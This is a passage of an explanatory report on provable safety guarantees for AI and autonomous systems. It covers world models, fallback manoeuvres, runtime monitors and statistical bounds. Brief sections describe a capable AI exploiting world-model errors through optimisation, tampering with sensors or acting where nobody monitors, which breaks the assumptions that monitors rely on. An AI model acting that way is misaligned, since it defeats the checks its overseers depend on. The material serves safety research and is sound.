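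Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 safe moves share a cell with at least one unsafe move. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject those 3,000 safe moves, or 30 per cent, to reject every recorded unsafe move. This percentage depends on the size of the cells and falls to zero if every move has its own cell, so it is more useful for comparing models than as an absolute measure.

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a visual navigation task. The first added a safety classifier to an existing world model, and the second trained the world model partly on safety labels. The third trained a separate network on the safety labels and left the world model unchanged. The separate network had the lowest overlap. With all three filters set to the same limit on accepted hazards, it also refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. So a filter can become less cautious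 by keeping the details relevant to safety, without modeling everything else in more detail.

Any checker that never approves an unsafe program must also fail to approve some safe ones. For any such checker, Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, constructs a program that searches for the checker's approval of itself and performs a forbidden action if it finds it. The checker can never approve this program, since approval would make it unsafe. The program therefore searches forever without doing anything forbidden, so it is safe.

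Such programs are contrived, and we lose little by refusing them. In a test of all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, Pérez-Acle's sound methods settled 98.2 per cent of the safety questions. We lose more with crude rules. A rule that accepts only systems with no forbidden operation anywhere approved 71.9 per cent of the safe systems with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. It refused the others because they contained a forbidden operation that they would never reach. Engineers already accept losses of this kind in operating systems, where the eBPF verifier rejects any kernel extension that it can't prove safe.

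### When any action might be dangerous

In open-ended settings, a cautious model may rule out nearly everything. One critic of Dalrymple's 2023 plan illustrated this online with a modest requirement, that a screen always correctly shows which program is running on a computer. An AI could violate this requirement by exploiting a security flaw that nobody has discovered. Unless the model included every such flaw, or somebody verified all the software and hardware, the model would have to treat any unfamiliar computation as a possible attack.

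A defender of the plan accepted the last option. The verifier would need to show only that each action is very unlikely to exploit a flaw in the computer, not that the computer has no flaws. Developers would also penalise the AI in training whenever the model could not rule out an attack, which would teach the AI to prefer simple actions that are easy to verify. The critic replied that nobody had a method for proving that ordinary interactions with large programs are very unlikely to exploit a flaw, at least not without so many false alarms that the AI would be uncompetitive.

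Machine-written proofs about widely used software libraries have weakened the objection that a conservative model is too cautious to be useful. For example, if somebody has proved that an image decoder handles every permitted file safely, the model no longer has to treat each unfamiliar picture as a possible attack on the decoder. But most software has no such proof.

Even rare rejections add up over a long task. If the model rejects 1 per cent of harmless steps at random, an AI completes a 20-step task without a rejection about 82 per cent of the time, but a 500-step task only about 0.7 per cent of the time. After a rejection, the AI can often try another route, but only if the model allows one.

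Persuasion is harder to deal with, because better software proofs don't show which messages are harmless, so the verifier would still have to reject even "good morning". Designers can restrict what the AI may say. For example, ACAS X has a short, fixed list of advisories, so people can examine each one in advance. But a general assistant writes a new message each time, and restricting it to a fixed list would remove much of its value.

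### Narrow tasks and fallback actions

The usual reply is that an AI can be useful without being allowed to do everything. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with tasks that are easy to specify, such as making computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. For self-driving cars, they propose a full set of rules for listed driving situations and a smaller set of core safety rules for everything else. Monitors would check whether the world model's assumptions still held, and a backup system would take over if they did not.

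A fallback action also shortens the period a proof has to cover. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the method for cars. The planner starts with a verified emergency manoeuvre, such as braking to a safe stop. It accepts a new plan only if another verified manoeuvre will be available at the next step, and otherwise carries out the manoeuvre it already has. By induction, the car always has a safe way to stop, so the proof doesn't require a prediction of the whole journey.

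The choice of manoeuvre affects how cautious the car must be. A car travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 3.5 seconds if it brakes at 4 m/s², and in about 1.7 seconds if it brakes twice as hard. If a pedestrian can walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s, the car has to avoid a circle around the pedestrian's starting position with a radius of 7 metres when it brakes gently and 3.5 metres when it brakes hard. Gentle braking makes the forbidden area four times as large.

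The fallback can also be used to supervise a system that nobody can verify directly. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model makes driving decisions, a verifier checks them against the possible movements of other vehicles, and a fail-safe manoeuvre is always available.

A system that uses its fallback too often can also be safe but fail at its task. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three methods on a robot that shares a narrow hallway with a moving obstacle and can retreat into a side pocket. Two kept the robot safe but sent it back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it never reached its goal. They left the normal controller in charge for 28.8 and 55.3 per cent of the steps. The third let the robot leave the pocket as soon as a later retreat was provably possible. It left the normal controller in charge for 87.5 per cent of the steps, and the robot reached its goal.

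This reply is convincing for machines that can stop safely, but weaker where stopping can cause harm, as with a power grid or a surgical robot halfway through an operation. It also doesn't meet the 2023 plan's goal of making very powerful AI usable. Another online critic asked how the plan would handle a robot factory designed by such an AI, household robots, or software written for people to run. Each would need a broad model of its surroundings, and a developer who skipped the proof could offer them sooner.

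### Specifications that hold in every possible world

The most conservative model allows anything to happen. This is level 5 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, and it makes almost every specification that people care about impossible to prove.

No AI can satisfy the specification "nobody gets hurt" in every possible world, because in some worlds somebody gets hurt whatever the AI does. Nor can any AI satisfy the weaker specification that it never causes an injury. Any message the AI might send sets off an explosion in some possible world, and in another world the AI's silence sets one off, so even an AI that does nothing fails.

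The only claims that can still be proved are about the system's own inputs and outputs, such as that a program never sends more than 100 messages a day. As explained earlier, such claims cannot rule out an overflow or an injury. Strictly, they also hold only for the program as a mathematical object, because the possible worlds include some in which the computer's chips malfunction. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this level for sensors and consider it unattainable for social phenomena. Even a sensor would need some assumptions about physics.

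Engineers can get around the restriction by writing their assumptions into the claim. For example, "If at most 10 litres flow in each minute, the tank never overflows" can hold in every world where the drain works as described. Adding the drain's behaviour as a second condition makes the claim hold in all worlds. But these conditions are assumptions from the old world model, moved into the claim, and somebody still has to find out whether they are true.

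### The measured cost of caution

Robotics provides some of the clearest measurements of how much caution reduces usefulness. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, within reach of a robot arm. They then simulated how much of its planned movement the arm would complete under different safety methods, compared with an arm that ignored the people. The table shows the results with a blunt tool for the four methods they class as provably safe under their assumptions.

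| What the safety check takes into account | Movement completed | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone is within 1.17 metres of the robot's base | 6.8% | 0.09 ms |
| Where each body part is and how far it could move at up to 1.6 m/s | 59.2% | 0.15 ms |
| Also how much impact each body part can withstand if the robot traps it | 82.3% | 0.36 ms |
| Also whether the robot could trap the body part or would only knock it away | 92.6% | 0.41 ms |

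More detail made the check about four times slower but let the robot do nearly 14 times as much. Part of the gain came from a change in the specification. The first two methods stop the robot before anyone can touch it, while the last two allow contact below the limits for pain and injury. On a real robot, the last method completed 93.7 per cent of the movement, compared with 55.9 per cent for the second. In the simulation, the last method also completed more than three common methods that lack a proof, which managed between 38.5 and 83.4 per cent, so a proof doesn't have to make a robot slower than it would be with those methods.

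These checks are fast because they represent arms and robot parts as simple rounded shapes. More exact calculations can be too slow. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, explains that working out exactly which states allow a safe continuation takes too much computation to repeat for every new environment a robot meets. He trains neural networks in advance to approximate the answer. This makes the extra detail practical to use, but an approximation needs its own proof before it can support a guarantee.

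Conservative models are much harder to use in crowds than at a workbench. If every pedestrian may walk in any direction, the areas they might reach soon cover all the free space. The robot then finds no clear path and "freezes", as *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes. Performance suffers even before the robot freezes. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one experiment in which performance fell threefold at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots froze only at 0.55.

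*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* argues that a robot can freeze in a crowd even with perfect predictions of each person's path, if it has no model of how people cooperate with it. People usually make room for one another. A conservative model allows them either to step aside or to stand still, so a proof can't assume that they will step aside.

Traffic rules can supply some of the facts that a conservative model lacks. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses a no-overtaking sign to reduce the area that another car might occupy, which leaves the automated car more room for a safe path. The guarantee then no longer covers a driver who overtakes illegally.

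Caution can reduce performance much less when the robot's task is simpler, although the evidence comes from learned filters, most of which have no formal proof. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), a filter that stopped a robot hand from dropping things lowered the hand's success rate from 95.2 to 91.5 per cent, and from 75.6 to 67.2 per cent when the task required more precise positioning. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), two filters each kept about 98 per cent of simulated races safe. The car took 111 seconds to complete two laps and overtook about once per race with the filter designed only to avoid danger. It took 97 seconds and overtook nearly ten times per race with the filter that also took account of its goal.

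Sometimes caution barely reduces performance, while removing it can be dangerous. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) tested a vehicle on 11 tracks with a filter that made a cautious assumption about the tyres' grip. The vehicle averaged 12.66 metres a second, compared with 13.07 with a filter that used the correct grip, and it stayed within the safety limits with both. But when the true grip was 0.72, the vehicle broke the limits in 73 per cent of trials if the filter assumed 0.92, and in 17 per cent if it assumed 0.52.

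## What does a proof about the model tell us about the world?

The vehicle in the last example exceeded its limits because its safety filter assumed more grip than the tyres had. A formal proof with the same assumption would have failed in the same way. A proof derives conclusions from the model's rules, so it cannot show that the rules are true.

For example, engineers could use the same proof for two water tanks, one of which has an unrecorded second inlet. The proof checker would accept the proof both times, and only a person who inspects or measures the tanks could find out which one has the second inlet.

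A more detailed model doesn't remove the problem. Sound abstractions can connect the tank model to more and more detailed ones, but the chain has to end somewhere, and the only evidence for the last model is observation.

Tegmark and Omohundro write that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". This is true in mathematics, where no AI can make seven an even number. For an event such as an overflow or an injury, "provably impossible" means impossible in the model, so it can still happen if the model is wrong.

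### Errors that add up

The bound that Dalrymple and colleagues offer for an unreliable model has a short derivation. Suppose a proof covers n steps. Let ε be an upper limit on the probability that the model is wrong at a step, given that it was right at every earlier one. For a model that lists possible next states, "wrong" means that the real next state is not on the list. If the model is right at every step, the real course of events is one of its rollouts, and the proof covers it. The probability of this is at least

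(1 − ε) × (1 − ε) × … × (1 − ε) = (1 − ε)ⁿ.

For 10,000 steps, the bound is about 37 per cent if ε is 0.0001 and 99 per cent if ε is 0.000001. The system may be much safer than this, because many model errors are harmless but the calculation counts every one as a possible disaster.

The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ requires the error probability at each step to be at most ε, whatever happened earlier. If engineers know only that the overall error probability at each step is at most ε, the bound weakens to 1 − nε, which is zero for 10,000 steps and an ε of 0.0001. If the starting state lies outside the permitted range with probability δ, perhaps because a sensor reads too low, the original bound falls to (1 − δ)(1 − ε)ⁿ.

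Establishing a small ε takes a great deal of evidence. By the standard applied earlier to the autonomous car, engineers would have to observe about three million steps without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that ε is below one in a million. If each step lasts an hour, this takes about 340 years. With steps of one second, it takes only 35 days, but 10,000 steps then cover less than three hours. Whatever the step length, a bound of 99 per cent for any period requires error-free observation for about 300 times that period.

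Engineers with 300 similar tanks could collect the data 300 times faster. But tanks in the same region have the same weather, so a year without a storm would provide little evidence about storms at any of them.

### An AI that finds the model's mistakes

These statistics also assume that future steps resemble the observed ones. An AI that plans with the model can violate this assumption without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance that a model error makes it look better than any sound plan. The AI would choose a flawed plan 0.1 per cent of the time if it picked at random, but if it picks the plan with the best predicted result, it chooses a flawed one whenever there is one, which is about 63 per cent of the time.

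A verifier does not correct this, because it rejects a dangerous plan only when the model predicts the danger. If dangerous plans tend to achieve more, the AI will often propose one whose danger the model misses, and the verifier will wrongly approve it.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar problem with safety specifications, in which a simple measure of harm may agree with human judgement in ordinary situations but stop agreeing once an AI optimises for it (Goodhart's law). They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the AI is good at planning. The same reasoning applies to the world model. Its average error over recorded states matters less than its error in the worst state the AI can reach, where its predictions may be certain to be wrong.

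One defence is to extend the specification so that the system must also stay within the conditions where the model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for models based on physics. If engineers have tested a robot arm at speeds of up to one metre a second, they can prove that the controller never exceeds that speed. This works because speed is part of the model, but the same method can't keep the arm away from a loose cable that nobody has included in the model.

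### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson made one of the most detailed cases against relying on such proofs in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Omohundro answered him in an online discussion, and Ammann responded to critics of the approach in 2025.

Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of formal rules. Omohundro replies that the rules for everyday events are complete. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the standard theory of particles, together with general relativity, describes everything in ordinary human experience. Carroll's claim covers energies up to 10¹¹ electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Dalrymple and colleagues also believe that current theories are completely accurate in some domains.

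Even if Carroll is right, this reply fails for most of biology. Nobody can calculate from particle physics what a virus will do to a patient. Another participant in the discussion objected that nobody has derived even the freezing of water from the fundamental theory without observations to guide the approximations. A medical model needs rules about cells and organs, which are missing.

The reply is stronger for engineering. Omohundro notes that engineers build the world's five million bridges using equations and tables of material properties whose limits they know. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. So an incomplete model can support very reliable structures. But bridge designers leave generous margins and want the bridge to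 stand. One commenter claimed he could easily follow all the design rules and still build a bridge that collapsed. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, which he considers a reason to develop stricter models.

Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect accurate enough data on a person's starting state. He cites a Google project that mapped one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

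However, a proof needs only a range that contains the starting state. One of Omohundro's examples is a weight on a spring. If m is its mass, k the stiffness of the spring, v its speed and x its distance from rest, the energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. The second term cannot exceed the total, so x is never more than √(2E/k). If k is 100 newtons per metre and the energy is at most 2 joules, the weight always stays within 20 centimetres of its resting point. Nobody has to know where it started or how fast it was moving.

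Ammann's 2025 response also defends conservative models, which only need to include the true state among the possibilities they cover. This answers Dickson when the system is safe whichever of those possibilities is true. It doesn't help with claims about how a person will react to a message, for the reasons given earlier.

Dickson also argues that such proofs have no precedent for physical systems in use, although they would be very valuable. His closest example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but the result did not cover the descent itself or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. If verification removed only the software risk, the failure rate would drop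 from about 50 to 40 per cent.

Omohundro answers that formal methods were too laborious for most uses, and that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce. The machine-written software proofs of 2026 support this prediction. They also suggest that Dickson was too pessimistic about software, since he expected that only superintelligent systems would be of major help against serious threats, if any AI would. But he had accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems. He thought the main difficulties would be in the models and specifications, and proofs about compiled code provide little evidence against that.

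One participant in the discussion offered ACAS X as a counterexample. The theorem about it was useful, but it depends on the assumptions about pilots and position data described earlier. ACAS X is therefore a precedent for a useful proof about a model of a physical system, but Dickson is right that there is no precedent for a guarantee about the physical world that doesn't rely on such assumptions.

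Dickson also asks how the buyer of a DNA synthesiser could know that the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes, with no altered circuits or manufacturing defects. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. This helps after the machine leaves the factory, but the buyer still has to trust the factory or somebody who inspects it. Dickson thinks online services are even harder, because a user can't tell whether the AI they are using is the one that was verified. FlashProve, the prototype described earlier, weakens this objection by proving which language model produced a reply.

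### Does every safety method need a model?

The most general reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is correct and useful, because a regulator can dispute the statement "at most 10 litres flow in each minute" more easily than an assumption hidden in training data.

They also argue that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a specification holds, then presumably no other method can ensure it either. This is less convincing. A road test exposes a car to real drivers, some of whose behaviour nobody knows how to model. The testers have to assume that future traffic will resemble past traffic, but they don't have to write down how people drive. Such a test can provide useful evidence even without an adequate model, though the evidence is weaker than a valid proof in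 an accurate model would be.

The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "guarantee". Dickson says he would find the claims much more reasonable if researchers used formal models only for rough estimates of failure rates. The probability bounds that Dalrymple and colleagues accept are close to such estimates. If researchers estimate ε from observations, (1 − ε)ⁿ is also an estimate, however rigorous the proof inside the model.

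### Testing the model against the system

Engineers look for model errors with conformance testing. They run the real system and, for each recorded step from state s to state s′ under action a, check that s′ is in F(s, a), the set of next states the model allows. If the tank goes from 60 to 72 litres in one minute, the model's inflow limit of 10 litres per minute is wrong and the proof does not apply to the tank.

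Real measurements rarely match a model exactly, so engineers often allow a tolerance. Suppose that for every way the level in the real tank could change over time, some rollout of the model stays within 2 litres of it. A proof that the model's level never exceeds 98 litres then shows that the real level never exceeds 100. The tolerance makes the proof harder, because the model's level has to stay at least 2 litres below the real limit.

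Testing can show that the tolerance is too small, but it can't prove that the tolerance is large enough unless the system is small enough to try every case. Pan and colleagues tried every case in their games and found proofs that did not transfer. In larger systems, testers have to choose which cases to try. The game experiments suggest that they should concentrate on the assumptions that the proof uses, such as the tank's inflow and drain, and on the situations that the AI's plans lead to.

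Testers can check an assumption only if somebody has stated it. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that learned world models often predict well but leave out much of the information that a safety case needs, often including operating limits, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints. Zou describes a self-driving car that engineers have validated for certain weather and sensor conditions. The car has to detect when those conditions no longer hold and work out what that means for safe driving.

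Zou adds that a model can learn which events occur together without learning what would happen if somebody changed the conditions. Suppose the drivers in the training data slowed down in fog and had few accidents. A model might then predict that fog is harmless, and an AI that trusted it might not slow down. A proof based on this model would contain the same mistake.

Large projects can also have several inconsistent models. Zou notes that the perception system, the simulator, the monitors and the safety case may treat uncertainty or acceptable risk differently. A proof about the simulator's version of "safe visibility" may not apply to the version the car uses on the road.

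*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes models that represent causes, uncertainties and the conditions for safe operation in a form that a machine can check. The paper demonstrates the method by deriving safety requirements for self-driving cars. Explicit conditions make it easier to see what testers need to measure, but somebody still has to think of each hazard. The proposal includes monitoring during operation to deal with remaining errors.

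### Monitors and fallbacks

A runtime monitor checks the model's assumptions while the system operates and triggers a fallback action if one fails. A monitor on the tank could shut the inlet whenever the level rose by more than 10 litres in a minute.

A good monitor can greatly improve the bound. Suppose it catches a share d of all model errors early enough for the fallback to prevent harm. The probability of an uncaught error at each step is then at most ε(1 − d). If ε is 0.0001 and d is 0.99, this is one in a million, and the bound for 10,000 steps rises from 37 to 99 per cent. But d is hard to measure, because nobody can count the errors that both the engineers and the monitor have missed. Engineers can introduce faults deliberately and see how many the monitor catches, but this tests it only on faults they have thought of.

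Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting the AI operate for a limited period, after which it stops unless the verifier approves it again. Each proof then covers fewer steps and is easier to find. For 100 steps and an ε of 0.0001, the bound is 99 per cent. But over 100 such periods in a row, or 10,000 steps, the bound is still about 37 per cent. Renewing approval reduces the total risk only if the engineers learn something between periods, such as that an assumption has failed.

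In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) carry out part of the proof while the system is running. In their case study, one satellite approaches another and must stay inside a region from which it has a clear line of sight. Six numbers describe its relative position and velocity, and a small neural network serves as the barrier function. An existing tool took 50 seconds to verify the smallest network over all states, but it had not finished after two hours on a larger network with eight layers of 16 units each.

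The monitor checks only what could matter soon. At each control step, which lasts a tenth of a second, it does the following:

1. It observes the satellite's state and calculates a region that contains every state the satellite could reach within a chosen time. It doesn't need to know how the controller works, only the limits on its thrust.
2. If the region contains no unsafe state, the flight continues.
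3. If the region does contain an unsafe state, the monitor finds the barrier's boundary between that state and the satellite, and verifies the barrier conditions along the part of the boundary inside the region.
4. If the conditions fail anywhere there, it issues a warning and can trigger a fallback.

This saves a lot of computation. A grid with 100 points for each of the six numbers has 10¹² points, while a single path through the same space needs only about 100. The region around the satellite is larger than a single path but far smaller than the whole space. On 323 simulated flights, the checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 100 milliseconds available.

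The monitor also has to check far enough ahead to leave time for the fallback. Suppose it observes the state every τ seconds, each check takes up to τ seconds, and the fallback needs h seconds. A check that starts now must cover the next 2τ + h seconds, because the result of the next check may not arrive for 2τ seconds and the fallback then needs another h seconds. If τ is 0.1 seconds and a car needs 3.5 seconds to stop, each check must cover 3.7 seconds.

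Looking further ahead produces more warnings. With one faulty barrier function, the monitor warned on five of the 323 flights when it looked four seconds ahead and on 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Some of the extra warnings may have been unnecessary because, as Henzinger and colleagues observe, an incorrect barrier function can still be good enough in the parts of the space that a system visits.

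The study shows that a computer can check a certificate fast enough during operation, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the model is wrong. In the case study, the monitor predicted the satellite's motion with a simplified linear model. If a thruster jammed and pushed harder than the assumed limit, the satellite could leave the predicted region without a warning. Still, each prediction starts from a new observation, so the model has to be accurate only for the next 20 seconds.

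### Harm that comes too quickly

A monitor can prevent harm only if the system has enough room for error. Let m be the distance to the nearest unsafe state and v the speed at which the system approaches it once an assumption has failed. If detection takes t₁ seconds and the fallback takes t₂, the monitor works only if

v × (t₁ + t₂) < m.

Suppose the tank is at 79 litres when a second pipe raises the total inflow to 20 litres a minute, and the monitor reads the level once a minute. The next reading is 99 litres. Even with the drain open, the operators then have only 12 seconds to shut the inlets before the tank overflows. If the inflow is 25 litres a minute instead, the tank overflows before the next reading.

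The model does not supply v, because one of its assumptions has failed. The engineers need a second model with weaker assumptions, for example that the pipes cannot physically deliver more than 30 litres a minute. Dalrymple and colleagues describe such models for the backup systems of self-driving cars. The guarantee for the monitored tank then depends on the second model, and the tank can still overflow if that model is wrong.

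Some harm, such as an explosion or the publication of a secret key, is irreversible as soon as it happens, so the fallback is useless if a monitor detects the harm only afterwards. Other harm starts slowly but is noticed too late. If the number of infections doubles every three days and doctors notice the outbreak after three weeks, 128 times as many people are infected as at the start. A capable AI could also tamper with the sensors or cause harm in a place that nobody monitors.

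In these cases, the check has to happen before the action, when the only evidence about its consequences is a prediction. Designers can require a delay or a person's approval for such actions, but a person who relies on the same world model is likely to miss its errors too.

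## What guarantees remain when no proof can be found?

For many detailed models, a verifier will run out of time before it finds a proof or a violation. Engineers can then fall back on weaker guarantees, which differ in what they establish and in the assumptions they depend on.

| Method | What it delivers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled rollouts | A limit on how often the model predicts failure | Later cases come from the same distribution as the samples |
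| Rare-event methods | An estimate of a very small failure probability | Engineers know how failures develop |
| Conformal prediction | An error range that a stated share of future cases will stay within | Future cases resemble past ones |
| Bayesian bound | A limit on the real probability of harm from an action | The true theory is among those considered |
| Check of a single plan | A proof about that plan | The model is right while the plan lasts, and a safe fallback follows |
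| Proof of execution | Evidence that a computer ran a program correctly | Standard cryptographic assumptions |

### Sampling rollouts

Engineers can run the model many times from randomly chosen starting states. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. So if no run fails, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below about 3/n, which is the standard applied earlier to the autonomous car. Showing that the risk is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. If each run takes an hour, the test would take about 340 years on one machine, or about four months on a thousand.

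The number of runs needed does not depend on how many variables the model has, so sampling avoids the state explosion. It also works for any model that a computer can run, including a neural network. But sampling requires a probability for every chance event, so engineers can't use it directly on a model that only lists what a person might do.

A low failure probability also leaves room for surprises. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, point out that samples can miss only a tiny share of the probability and still miss a region far from every state they found. Suppose engineers want to map all the states a system can reach, to within a distance r. Let d be the number of variables, R the radius of the starting region, g the most that the distance between two states can grow during the period, and δ the permitted chance of a bad map. In the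 worst case, any method based on independent samples needs at least

(gR/r)ᵈ × ln(1/(2δ)) / 2ᵈ⁺¹

samples. If distances can double, r is a tenth of R and δ is 5 per cent, this is about 1.2 million samples for six variables and 1.2 trillion for twelve. In experiments with a simulated robot arm, choosing the starting states cleverly reduced the error, but the difficulty still grew with the number of variables.

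For a single neural network, engineers can sometimes calculate a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output, instead of a statistical estimate. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the possible inputs into regions and looks for those where the output is always safe or always unsafe. If the safe regions have a total probability of 0.97 and the unsafe ones 0.01, the probability of a safe output is between 0.97 and 0.99. An unlucky sample can widen this range, but the range is still correct because the program uses samples only to decide where to draw the boundaries between regions.

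### Rare failures

Rare-event methods need fewer runs because they steer the simulation towards failure and then correct for the steering. In the earlier tank example, the level each minute rises by one litre with probability 1/3 or falls by one litre with probability 2/3, and the run ends if the tank empties. Starting from 80 litres, the level reaches 100 in about one run in a million.

An engineer can divide this climb into ten stages of two litres. The engineer starts runs at 80 and counts how many reach 82, then starts new runs from 82 and counts how many reach 84, and so on up to 100. About 1/4 of the runs succeed at each stage, so the estimated probability of the whole climb is about (1/4)¹⁰, or just under one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage, this takes 10,000 short runs instead of millions of full ones.

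Importance sampling is even faster here. The engineer swaps the two probabilities, so that the tank almost always fills, and counts each overflow as 2⁻²⁰ of a failure. This weight is correct because any path from 80 to 100 has 20 more rises than falls, so swapping the probabilities makes each such path 2²⁰ times more likely.

Both methods work because the engineer knows that failures develop through a slow rise in the water level. Suppose the level sensor also jams in one run in 100,000, and the tank always overflows when it does. The true risk is then about 11 in a million, but 10,000 short runs will probably not include a jam, so the estimate stays near one in a million. In a model of a hospital or a power grid, engineers may not know which quantity to watch, and both methods are most likely to miss the failures that the engineers haven't thought of.

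### Calibrating on past errors

Conformal prediction uses real outcomes to bound a model's prediction error, so it can account for errors in the model that sampling from it cannot reveal. Suppose engineers have 99 past predictions of a tank's level and have measured the error of each. They sort the errors by size and take the 95th smallest, say 2 litres. If the next case resembles the past ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it is at most 2 litres with a probability of at least 95 per cent. With n past cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the limit is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

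The engineers don't need to know how the model works or how its errors are distributed. But for a miss rate of one in a million, they need at least 999,999 past cases.

These guarantees also need the cases to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the cases is equally probable. Successive minutes of the same storm are not exchangeable. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) avoids this problem by scoring whole trajectories that are independent of one another. A capable AI can also break exchangeability by choosing actions that nobody took in the past.

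Even when the condition holds, the 95 per cent is an average. If a tenth of all days are stormy, the limit could hold on 99 per cent of the dry days and only 59 per cent of the stormy ones. The figure is also an average over the different sets of past cases that engineers might have collected. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that some variants give a guarantee for the particular set collected, which is closer to the sampling bound.

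*Neural Barriers* (2026) relaxes the exchangeability condition by weighting the past cases and continually updating them from a queue. This should help with gradual changes, such as a pump wearing out, but the past cases cannot include the first example of a new kind of failure. Ghosh considers conformal ranges useful in operation but ranks them below error formulas derived from a model's structure. He does not accept uncalibrated confidence scores as certificates.

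### Checks of learned safety certificates

Engineers often train a neural network to serve as a barrier function when a system has too many variables for the classical methods. Training does not guarantee that the barrier's conditions hold everywhere. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to check them after training.

In a sampling check, engineers draw N random starting states from the region that the network classifies as safe, simulate the system from each, and count the failures, k. They then look for an ε and a β that satisfy

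Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate were ε. If the inequality holds, the failure rate in the region is at most ε with confidence of at least 1 − β. With no failures, the condition becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, and setting β to 5 per cent gives the 3/n rule again.

Wang and colleagues applied this check to a simulated racing car, with a million starting states and two seconds of driving from each. They set ε at 1 per cent and the confidence at 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, which allows about 9,370 failures. Depending on the training method, the certified region covered between 21 and 51 per cent of the drivable region on average. Even at this confidence, up to one in 100 starting states in the certified region may still lead to a crash within two seconds.

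Learned certificates can still be safer than ones derived from a theorem whose assumptions are false. In a simpler racing task, one classical formula assumed that the controls had no limits and accounted only for the edge of the track. The car finished 68 per cent of its trials without a collision using this formula, and at least 99 per cent using the learned certificates.

To rule out failures between the sampled points, engineers need a limit on how quickly the barrier's condition can change. Suppose a quantity q must be at least 0 throughout a region and has a Lipschitz constant of 2, meaning that it changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. If q is 0.1 at a sampled point, it can't be negative anywhere within a distance of 0.05. If such neighbourhoods cover the region, the condition holds everywhere in it and the check amounts to a proof.

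However, as with any grid, the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* explains that if the points are random, engineers no longer have to allow for a share of violations, but the guarantee still holds only with a certain confidence, because an unlucky sample may leave gaps. They also have to prove the limit of 2, since an estimate from samples might be too low.

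### The most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues try to bound the real probability of harm when nobody knows which of several models is right. If one of the models is correct, and an action is allowed only when the risk is acceptable under the model that predicts the most harm, then the true risk is acceptable too. But a single absurd model could block every action, so the method drops models that the data have made implausible.

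Each theory starts with a prior probability. Its posterior probability is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability that the theory assigned to the observed data. The method ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts.

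Suppose three theories about a pump have posteriors of 90, 8 and 2 per cent, and the probabilities they give for an action causing a flood are 0.1, 2 and 50 per cent, respectively. If α is 0.05, the method drops the third theory and the bound is 2 per cent. If α is 0.01, the method keeps all three and the bound rises to 50 per cent. The average of the three flood probabilities, weighted by the posteriors, is 1.25 per cent.

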